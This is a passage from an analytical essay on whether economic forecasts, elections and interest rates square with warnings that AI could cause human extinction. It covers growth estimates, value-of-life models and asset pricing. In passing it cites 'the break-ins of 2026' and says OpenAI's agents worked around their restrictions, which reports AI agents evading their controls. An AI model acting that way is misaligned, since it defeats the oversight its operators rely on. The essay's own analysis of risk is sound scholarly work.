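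The study's most relevant question on the gap between belief and priority was whether people agreed with the Statement on AI Risk. After the talk, the share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. But almost everyone had agreed beforehand, and they did not have to rank AI against anything else. The talk made newcomers more worried, but there is no evidence on whether it changed how anyone votes, gives money or spends their time.

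### The vote in November 2026

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, and AI was not their most important issue. CBS News (2026) reported that voters named the economy first and the state of democracy second. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

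AI looks far more important in polls that let voters name several influences. More than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). These figures do not show that AI became more important to voters after June, when 6% chose it in The Argument's poll, because that poll limited them to two top issues. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so its 56% includes people who were thinking only of their electricity bills.

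Those bills helped make data centres part of the cost-of-living debate. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had also campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that groups supporting the AI industry spent heavily but struggled to turn their money into victories.

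It is hard to say how many votes the issue moved. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but also that most Republicans opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican. Inflation probably affected the result more. About two thirds of voters thought Donald Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voted for Democrats, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and might well have done so without the data centre issue.

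Local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because they asked about data centres alone. Trapnell (2026) counted 41 in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, about half of them in Ohio. Voters went against data centres in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects. Other counts are slightly higher, including one of 47 measures in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), with 44 results against data centres, one in favour and two undecided.

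Many results were lopsided. In Ohio, 79% of voters in Sunbury voted to ban large data centres and 87% in Perry approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Piqua voted two to one to ban data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta. In Kansas, one measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). These places are not typical, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But in a national Quinnipiac poll in March, 65% of Americans also said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community.

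Fear of extinction seems to have played little part in opposition to data centres. People in Ohio told WVXU about electricity prices, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Angela Huffman, who helped to organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI itself. Quinnipiac gave opponents only three reasons to choose from, none of them a fear of AI, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. CBS News did find that people who expect AI to do more harm than good were more opposed to a local data centre. Some of them may have worried about superintelligence, but worry about lost jobs or a general dislike of AI would produce the same pattern.

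These votes came closer than any of the opinion polls to showing how much money people would give up. Ohio's Chamber of Commerce warned that towns would lose jobs and tax revenue, and cited a study that put past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. Residents turned the money down anyway. In return, they hoped mostly for local and immediate benefits, such as quiet, farmland and water. They may not get cheaper electricity, because data centres raise energy costs across the state and a company can build in the next town.

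For the same reason, the bans will do little to slow AI. Projects that already have permits or are under construction will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU. The campaign group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout the state, and hopes to put it on the 2027 ballot. Even if it passed, companies could still train their models outside Ohio.

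## What economic forecasts say and what they leave out

Economists estimate AI's effect on a whole economy from the tasks people do at work. They can't add up projects that companies have already built or announced, as Ohio's Chamber of Commerce could when it put a dollar figure on data centres. Their estimates range from less than 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Almost none allow for the possibility that AI destroys the economy.

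### How to build a forecast

The best-known method comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applied a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings on single tasks add up. When a task becomes cheaper, the economy gains roughly the saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. If tasks worth 2% of GDP become 10% cheaper, for example, total factor productivity rises by about 0.2%. For AI the calculation is

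productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI can do × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving.

Acemoglu took the first input from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, which implied that AI could do 19.9% of tasks. He assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. His result implies an average saving of about 14.4% on that part:

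0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP rises more, by 1.1% to 1.6% according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because firms also invest in more equipment.

In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani made a far larger estimate, that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years after widespread adoption, or about 15% in total. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reports that the bank later attributed over 80% of the gap between this estimate and Acemoglu's to the following differences. Goldman assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of all work tasks, while Acemoglu assumed 4.6%. Goldman also counted displaced workers moving to other jobs and new tasks that AI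 would make possible, both of which Acemoglu left out.

Putting Goldman's 25% into Acemoglu's formula raises the gain in total factor productivity from 0.66% to 3.6%. If capital grows in step with output, labour productivity rises about one and a half times as much, or 5.4%. That is about a third of Goldman's 15%, so most of the rest has to come from workers changing jobs and from new tasks. This part of the estimate is the hardest to check because nobody can measure tasks that do not exist yet.

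The two estimates also cover different periods. Acemoglu looked ten years ahead, while Goldman's ten-year period starts only once most firms use AI. Goldman's economists were "quite sympathetic" to Acemoglu's view that automating many tasks would not be cost-effective within a decade.

Both estimates are now out of date. Acemoglu's ratings of what AI can do were made in 2023, well before today's AI agents.

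### Newer estimates

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same formula with different inputs. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimated that AI could affect 40% of GDP, twice Acemoglu's share. The estimate is higher because Arnon interpreted the same task ratings differently, not because AI had improved. The 2023 study gave a score of 0.5 to tasks where AI could do 50–90% of the work. Acemoglu took that score to mean half the work and excluded those tasks, while Arnon used the original definition and included them.

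He assumed labour cost savings of about 25%, the average in studies of customer service, programming, writing and similar work. The total saving is smaller because wages are only part of what a task costs. He added an adoption timetable based on personal computers, the internet and cloud computing, which 40–50% of workers were using ten years after launch. On that timetable, AI added 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and will add the most, about 0.2 points, in 2032. The effect then fades as firms run out of tasks to automate.

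The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, is more cautious. Its February 2026 outlook projects that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated an increase of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for the countries most exposed to AI, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

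| Forecast | Period | Measure | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | US total factor productivity | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 10 years after widespread adoption | US labour productivity | about 15% | just under 1.5 points |
| Arnon | To 2035 | US total factor productivity and GDP | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
| Arnon | To 2075 | US total factor productivity and GDP | 3.7% | 0.07 points |
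| Congressional Budget Office, via Third Way | 10 years | US total factor productivity | about 1% | 0.1 points |
| OECD, via Karger and colleagues | 10 years | Labour productivity in highly exposed countries | about 4–14% | 0.4–1.3 points |

Some institutions forecast only total growth, which includes any effect they expect from AI. Karger and colleagues compared nine such forecasts for the United States in 2025–2029. Eight, including those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD and the Congressional Budget Office, fell between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget expected 2.8%, but its figure reflects the administration's whole economic programme and is not an estimate of AI's effect.

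Goldman Sachs, also among the eight, thinks AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but it still expects ordinary growth this decade because it expects adoption to take time. Its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the boost to American GDP growth by 2034 at only 0.4 points. People who quote the 1.5 points as Goldman's forecast for the next ten years are misreading it.

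All the small estimates leave out some of the channels through which AI could affect growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while excluding the most important channels. Arnon acknowledges that his own calculation omits new products, new tasks and any effect on innovation. The omission matters because cheaper office work makes the economy larger once, whereas faster research could keep raising the growth rate. Economists have little data on the research channel yet, but leaving it out amounts to assuming its effect is zero.

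### No term for catastrophe

The task formula has no term for a disaster. Its inputs are shares of tasks and cost savings, so it always produces a gain. These inputs also describe an economy that still has workers, firms and customers. Such a forecast therefore estimates how much larger AI will make the economy if the economy keeps functioning.

A budget office can reasonably leave extinction out of its forecasts, because revenue plans would be of no use if humanity died out. When officials do discuss harm from AI, they usually mean lost jobs. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Michael Barr expected AI's long-run effects to be "profoundly positive" and warned of deep disruption to labour markets in the meantime. Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* does consider how AI might change the death rate, but it lists reduced mortality among the effects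 on the federal budget.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a rare exception in 2025. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr charted American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and projected it to 2050 along four lines. One extends the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year, which lasted through two world wars, the Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade.

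The other two lines show scenarios after a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign scenario, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and the line rises steeply. In the other, the machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and the line drops to zero.

Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for putting "much weight" on either extreme. They did not estimate the probability of either or say which was more likely, though they noted that scientists take the extinction scenario seriously enough to call for guidelines. They considered the extra 0.3 points more reasonable, which is the low end of Goldman's range of 0.3 to 3 points and would raise GDP per person in 2050 by only a few thousand dollars.

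Thornhill remarked in *Who's right about AI* on how rare it is for a central bank to model human extinction. Richey objected in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the Dallas Fed had not modelled anything, since neither extreme line on its chart came from a model or even a spreadsheet. He is right about that, and Wynne and Derr themselves called the lines hypothetical. But he took the chart as a sign of hype, although Wynne and Derr had dismissed both extremes in favour of a very modest gain. By 2026 the chart was circulating widely among investors and policy specialists, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. Anyone who saw it without the article could easily have taken the four lines for forecasts of equal standing.

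GDP per person is also an awkward measure of extinction, because with no output and no people it would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. And a lack of empirical evidence is weaker evidence against extinction than against the benign extreme of unlimited wealth. Growth would have to speed up before wealth became unlimited, and statisticians would notice. Extinction might not show up in GDP beforehand, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the behaviour of AI agents. Wynne and Derr wrote before the break-ins of 2026.

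Other economists have modeled the tradeoff between economic growth and the risk of extinction, or have examined interest rates for signs that investors expect either one. Neither kind of study is a GDP forecast.

### Economists told to assume fast progress

Most forecasts of small economic effects assume that AI will have limited capabilities. Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what would happen to the American economy if AI became extremely capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer on average.

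In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It can do years of research in months or days and outperform any freelance programmer, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario also requires these systems to be as cheap and reliable as people. On average, the economists gave it a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

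Each group gave these median forecasts of annual GDP growth, first on its overall view and then assuming rapid progress:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

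Even if machines became better than people at most work, the economists expected growth slightly below the 4.06% average of 1951–1973. By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger than in their overall forecast. They expected work to change more, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about 10 million of the lost workers. The richest tenth of households would hold 80% of all wealth, up from 71%.

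Economists most often gave slow adoption as the reason for their caution. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

Some researchers expect much faster growth. Karger and colleagues cite work on "explosive growth", in which AI automates research as well as production, so that more output pays for more AI, which speeds up output again. Growth of around 30% a year appears in that literature. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can broadly replace human labour. Every group's median forecast in the survey was far below 30%, but a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10% or more for the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years.

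The AI company Anthropic has described growth this decade well above the economists' 3.3%. The most extreme scenario in its *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32% higher by 2030, which would be about 7% a year over four years. Like the economists' forecasts, the scenario describes an economy that survives. Wages in office and other mental work would be 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs would grow faster.

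The survey's economists may not be typical of their profession. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known names. Participants were younger and more often European than the invitees, though weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

### What the survey reveals about catastrophe

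A few respondents brought up extinction. One economist wrote that under rapid progress people might lose control of AI or of global stability, possibly destroying most of civilisation, "thus reducing GDP growth to 0". But growth rates are a poor measure of catastrophe. Zero growth means that an economy stays the same size, whereas one that lost most of its people would shrink enormously, and a small group of survivors might later achieve respectable growth from a very small base.

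The researchers' charts also plot every forecast below 0% at the same point, so a respondent who feared extinction would look the same as one who feared a mild recession.

The respondents' pessimistic forecasts are more informative than their central ones. Each pessimistic forecast was a growth rate that the respondent thought actual growth had only a 10% chance of falling below. For 2045–2049 under rapid AI progress, the median was 1.0% among economists and 2.3% among AI experts. Anyone who put the chance of extinction by then above 10%, and took it into account, should have given a rate that reflected a collapse. So most respondents either thought extinction was less likely than that or left it out of their forecasts.

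The answers don't show whether respondents accounted for the risk of extinction in their economic forecasts. Many AI experts probably left it out, because the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, without assuming rapid progress. However, that survey covered different people, and the economy could still grow if humans were disempowered.

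### When both claims can be true

A forecast that AI will add 0.1 points to growth does not rule out that AI could be very dangerous, because economic forecasts and extinction warnings usually concern different kinds of AI. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what businesses will gain from AI over a decade, while Jacob Coxon fears future systems that can improve themselves. *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse* makes a similar point about Goldman's work on jobs, which concerns AI that automates particular tasks inside firms, not AI that can replace people at everything.

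Forecasts and warnings also describe different parts of the range of outcomes. A central forecast is a median, and a median is insensitive to a small chance of disaster. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance and expects 2.5% growth if humanity survives. The worst tenth of all outcomes is then extinction, and the overall median is the 44th percentile of the surviving cases:

(0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

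If growth in those cases varies about as much as the median economist expected for 2025–2029, with a 10% chance of falling below 1% and a 10% chance of exceeding 4%, the median drops only from 2.5% to about 2.3%. Someone could publish that ordinary forecast and also sign the Statement on AI Risk without contradicting themselves.

Slow adoption of AI holds back growth more than it reduces danger. Millions of firms have to reorganise their work before AI raises national output much, but losing control of a single system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Slow adoption may still give some protection, since an AI that does not yet run factories, banks or power stations has fewer ways to do harm.

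Some extinction estimates do conflict with the economic forecasts. If extinction before 2045 is more likely than not, the median outcome for that year is no economy, and 2.5% can't be an honest overall forecast. Geoffrey Irving's 50% is exactly at that threshold, if it covers those years. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is compatible with the economists' central forecast but not with their pessimistic one, unless the economists were setting extinction aside.

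The two sides also disagree about timing. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance by 2030, and superintelligence would be more capable than the AI in that scenario. A person who accepts their estimate can give at most a 14% chance to AI that capable killing everyone by 2030, and must give a much lower one unless they think such AI would nearly always kill everyone. The same research group has found that forecasters in its earlier tournament underestimated AI progress, so 14% may be too low. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* reports that several hundred experts surveyed by the Institute most often ranked AI's eventual importance with that of electricity and the car, which is hard to reconcile with superintelligence.

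The deepest disagreement remains even when everyone assumes the same level of AI capability. Karger and colleagues found that the economists in their study disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the dispute was about AI rather than economics. People who fear extinction expect very capable AI to transform or overpower human institutions, whereas the median economist expects institutions to absorb it, with growth of 3.5%.

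If economists are right that regulation, energy supplies and habit would restrain even very capable machines, some of the same restraints could slow an AI that was escaping control. Their low growth forecasts are therefore some evidence against the warnings. That evidence is weaker because economists have studied only technologies that people operated, and their findings may not apply to a system that works around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did.

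### The record so far

AI has not yet visibly changed national productivity. In Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, published a year after the bank's first report, Joseph Briggs said his team had not seen much impact on productivity growth. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman still found no effect on the overall economy, although companies that measured particular tasks reported a median gain of about 30%, mainly in customer support and software. Only 1% of S&P 500 companies had quantified AI's contribution to earnings. In May, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly saw "green shoots" of higher productivity but no evidence of mass unemployment, according to investingLive's *I don't see mass unemployment or displacement from AI* (2026).

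This is consistent with the small forecasts but barely tests them, because the effects they predict are still too small to detect. Arnon expected AI to add just 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027, and statisticians routinely revise productivity figures by more than that. It does not refute the large forecasts either, because Goldman's ten-year forecast period starts only after widespread adoption, and fewer than 20% of American business establishments were using AI at the time of Fortune's report.

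Supporters of the larger forecasts can also cite the productivity J-curve. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) describes how firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which lowers measured productivity, and see the gains later. This is a plausible account of earlier technologies, but it lets a forecaster explain away years of poor results. Goldman's expectation of a measurable effect on GDP from 2027 is more useful because it has a date and can be checked.

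One of Goldman's main inputs has hardly changed. In January 2026 its analysts estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours, according to Fortune (2026), close to the 25% of tasks in its earlier work, even though AI had improved enormously in between. The figure may always have been an estimate of what AI could eventually automate. In that case the analysts had no reason to raise it, but readers can learn little from it about what recent progress has changed.

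Job figures don't clearly show whether AI is reducing employment. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was not specific to firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Older predictions of enormous wealth have done badly so far. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that America's debt would look small by 2040, as Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* recalls. More than half that time has passed, and the Congressional Budget Office projects public debt of 175% of GDP by 2056, according to Brookings. Faster productivity growth would shrink the deficit if workers kept finding jobs, according to Yale researchers who modelled five years of growth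 at 2.5%, up from 1.8% over the last decade (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026).

Past growth supports modest forecasts. Even the information technology boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, which has recently been about 1% a year. The economists in Karger's survey gave an overall forecast of 1.2% a year for 2025–2029, and 2.0% if AI progress is rapid. That difference is large enough to be visible in official figures by the early 2030s.

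## Weighing extinction against growth on one scale

GDP forecasts don't account for extinction, but a government deciding whether to slow AI has to weigh that risk against growth. A few economists have tried to do this with the method that officials already use for road safety and air pollution. Depending on their assumptions, they conclude either that people should stop using advanced AI at once or that its benefits are worth a one-in-three chance of extinction.

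### A common unit for money and death

The method relies on the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of about that size.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this idea to extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), where he asked when people should continue AI's rapid progress and when they should stop. In the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he spread the $10 million over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old American might have left, which values a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption was around $40,000 a year, so a year of life was worth about six years' consumption.

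He also needed to know how much better off people would be if AI made them far richer. Economists measure this with utility, a number for how good a life is at a given level of consumption. Extinction counts as zero. If AI has a probability δ of killing everyone, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − δ) × u(after) ≥ u(before),

so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − u(before) / u(after).

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With a "risk aversion" of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the two versions are

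u(c) = 6 + ln c (logarithmic)

u(c) = 7 − 1/c (risk aversion 2)

and both give life today a utility of 6.

As a simpler illustration than any of Jones's, suppose that AI would immediately raise everyone's consumption tenfold if it did not kill them. With logarithmic utility, a person's utility would rise from 6 to 8.3, so they would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. With risk aversion of 2, utility would rise only to 6.9, and the limit would be about 13%. Utility in this second case can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

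### When to take the gamble

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. A year of life starts out worth six years' consumption, and its value rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, it takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has been 33%. With risk aversion of 2, it takes only four and a half years, during which consumption rises 57% and the total chance of extinction is 4%.

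If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so people should stop immediately, whichever utility function they have. Jones called both annual risks "completely made up".

In his second model, society faces a single gamble on AI. He calculated the highest risk worth taking, so he didn't need to estimate the risk itself. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

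| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk in exchange for unlimited consumption is 7.1%, about half of the 14% in the simple illustration. The illustration assumed that living standards would otherwise stay at today's level, whereas in Jones's model ordinary growth would eventually bring half of the benefit without that risk.

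Longer lives make a much bigger difference than more money. Jones supposed that an AI capable of such growth might also cure cancer and heart disease and halve the death rate. "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.," Jones (2025) wrote in slides for a talk, so extra years of life directly offset the risk of dying from AI. They also don't lose their value the way extra possessions do.

The table also shows which disagreements about probability matter. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below every limit, so anyone who accepts it should take the gamble under any of these assumptions. Geoffrey Irving's 50% is acceptable only with almost logarithmic utility, and even then only if AI brings unlimited consumption or longer lives. At risk aversion of 2 or 3, Evan Hubinger's 10% is too high to accept for any amount of income but acceptable for lives twice as long. Someone who shares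 his estimate and still wants to build superintelligence therefore has to rely mainly on cures that lengthen life.

Cures are a reason to use AI eventually, but both of Jones's models leave out the option of waiting until it is safer. He acknowledged that delay might be best while people can still lower the risk. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as in his numbers, waiting a year would mean extra deaths equal to roughly 0.5% of the population. Leaving aside the lost income, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's model posted online, also found that a pause was the best choice in some cases, after a correction to its code.

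### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) then assumed that companies will build advanced AI and asked what reducing the danger is worth. He started from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their economic activity. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, that works out to 5–10% of income a year, before allowing for how well the spending works.

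His main calculation has these inputs:

- The risk of extinction is 1%, at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A typical person's remaining life is worth 180 years' consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

He concluded from these that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. A third gave zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it.

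The 15.8% figure does not follow from the inputs. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model seems to weigh the full benefit against one year of lost consumption rather than ten. If it counted all ten years, the same inputs would justify no spending, and 15.8% would be the right amount if the risk were about 10%. The averages from the 10 million runs have the same problem.

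A simpler version of the argument still holds. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. At a value of $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, such as from 1% to 0.915%. The case for spending therefore depends on whether safety work could reduce the risk by that much, and nobody has measured how effective it is. According to Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact right amount to spend.

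Evidence on actual spending is poor. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, puts 1% of American GDP at roughly $290 billion a year and claims in its title that the shortfall is more than a thousandfold. If the shortfall is measured from that 1%, actual spending would be under $290 million. The writer had help from AI, and the figure is rough at best. Anyone making a proper count would also have to decide whether to include delays such as Anthropic's, since Americans' "spending" on Covid was mostly lost output.

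Jones's two papers address different questions, so their findings are compatible. In one, he finds a 29% risk acceptable in some cases when the only alternative is to go without AI. In the other, he finds that heavy spending is justified to reduce a risk of 1%. Similarly, a patient might accept a dangerous operation when the only alternative is no operation, and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon.

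### Adopting slowly or growing quickly

Daron Acemoglu, who made one of the smallest estimates of AI's effect on productivity, has also studied how fast to adopt a technology that might prove harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents a model in which people learn about the harm over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more harm later. Firms would adopt it too quickly on their own, because other people bear part of the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best results could come from combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

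Acemoglu and Lensman had in mind disasters that people survive and can learn from. With extinction, people could at best learn from warning signs such as the break-ins of 2026, if companies move slowly enough to respond to them.

A more surprising argument holds that faster progress usually makes humanity safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reasoned that every level of technology carries some danger for as long as people remain at it. Total risk is then roughly the sum, over all levels, of

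annual danger at that level × years spent there.

If a period of dangerous technology carries a 0.1% risk each year and lasts a century, the total risk is about 10%. If progress goes twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 5%. If progress stops during that period, the danger never ends and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Richer societies also spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The annual risk can therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, as pollution has done in some countries.

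In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticised studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. This is a fair objection to Jones's first paper, in which a society that rejects AI faces no threats. Such a society might in fact still face engineered viruses or nuclear war.

But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result gives little support to racing towards superintelligence. It concerns speeding up all technologies together, and they agree that delaying a dangerous one while advancing protective ones may work better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggested that, for AI, several years of such selective progress could be quite valuable. The result also concerns the danger of living with a technology, while the extinction warnings are mostly about the danger of building one, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If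 each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner does not change the overall risk. If rushing makes experiments more dangerous, faster growth raises transition risk, as a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) acknowledges.

Carl Shulman, quoted in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that an earlier version of the paper treated safety policy as one decision by all of humanity, when rival companies and countries decide separately. A richer America might want to pay for more safety but not do so for fear of China.

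Another reader, commenting on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, pointed out that stagnation could be better than growth if the danger ahead is very high. For example, a society with a constant extinction risk of 0.01% a year has about a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years. It might reasonably prefer that to an even chance of dying out within decades, even if surviving those decades would make it safe forever.

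### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might reveal what they believe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that people who expect either enormous wealth or extinction have little reason to save. To attract savings, borrowers would then have to offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest model,

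r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption and σ is people's willingness to move consumption from one time to another. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 1%, the rate is 2%. If investors expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. A risk of extinction has the same effect as greater impatience, because saving for a future that may not come makes less sense.

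In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

Low interest rates are weaker evidence about growth than this suggests. People also save more when the future is uncertain, and economic growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argued. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

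The prediction about extinction is firmer, since a higher risk of death raised interest rates in every model that Chow and colleagues considered. But other influences could easily hide the effect of a moderate risk. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, would add only about one percentage point to the ten-year rate. Irving's 50% would add about seven points if it covered the same period, so most investors evidently don't believe it. Their disbelief may not be well informed, however. An investor who foresees extinction gains little by betting on it unless other investors come to agree before it happens, so investors have little incentive to correct the rate if it is wrong.

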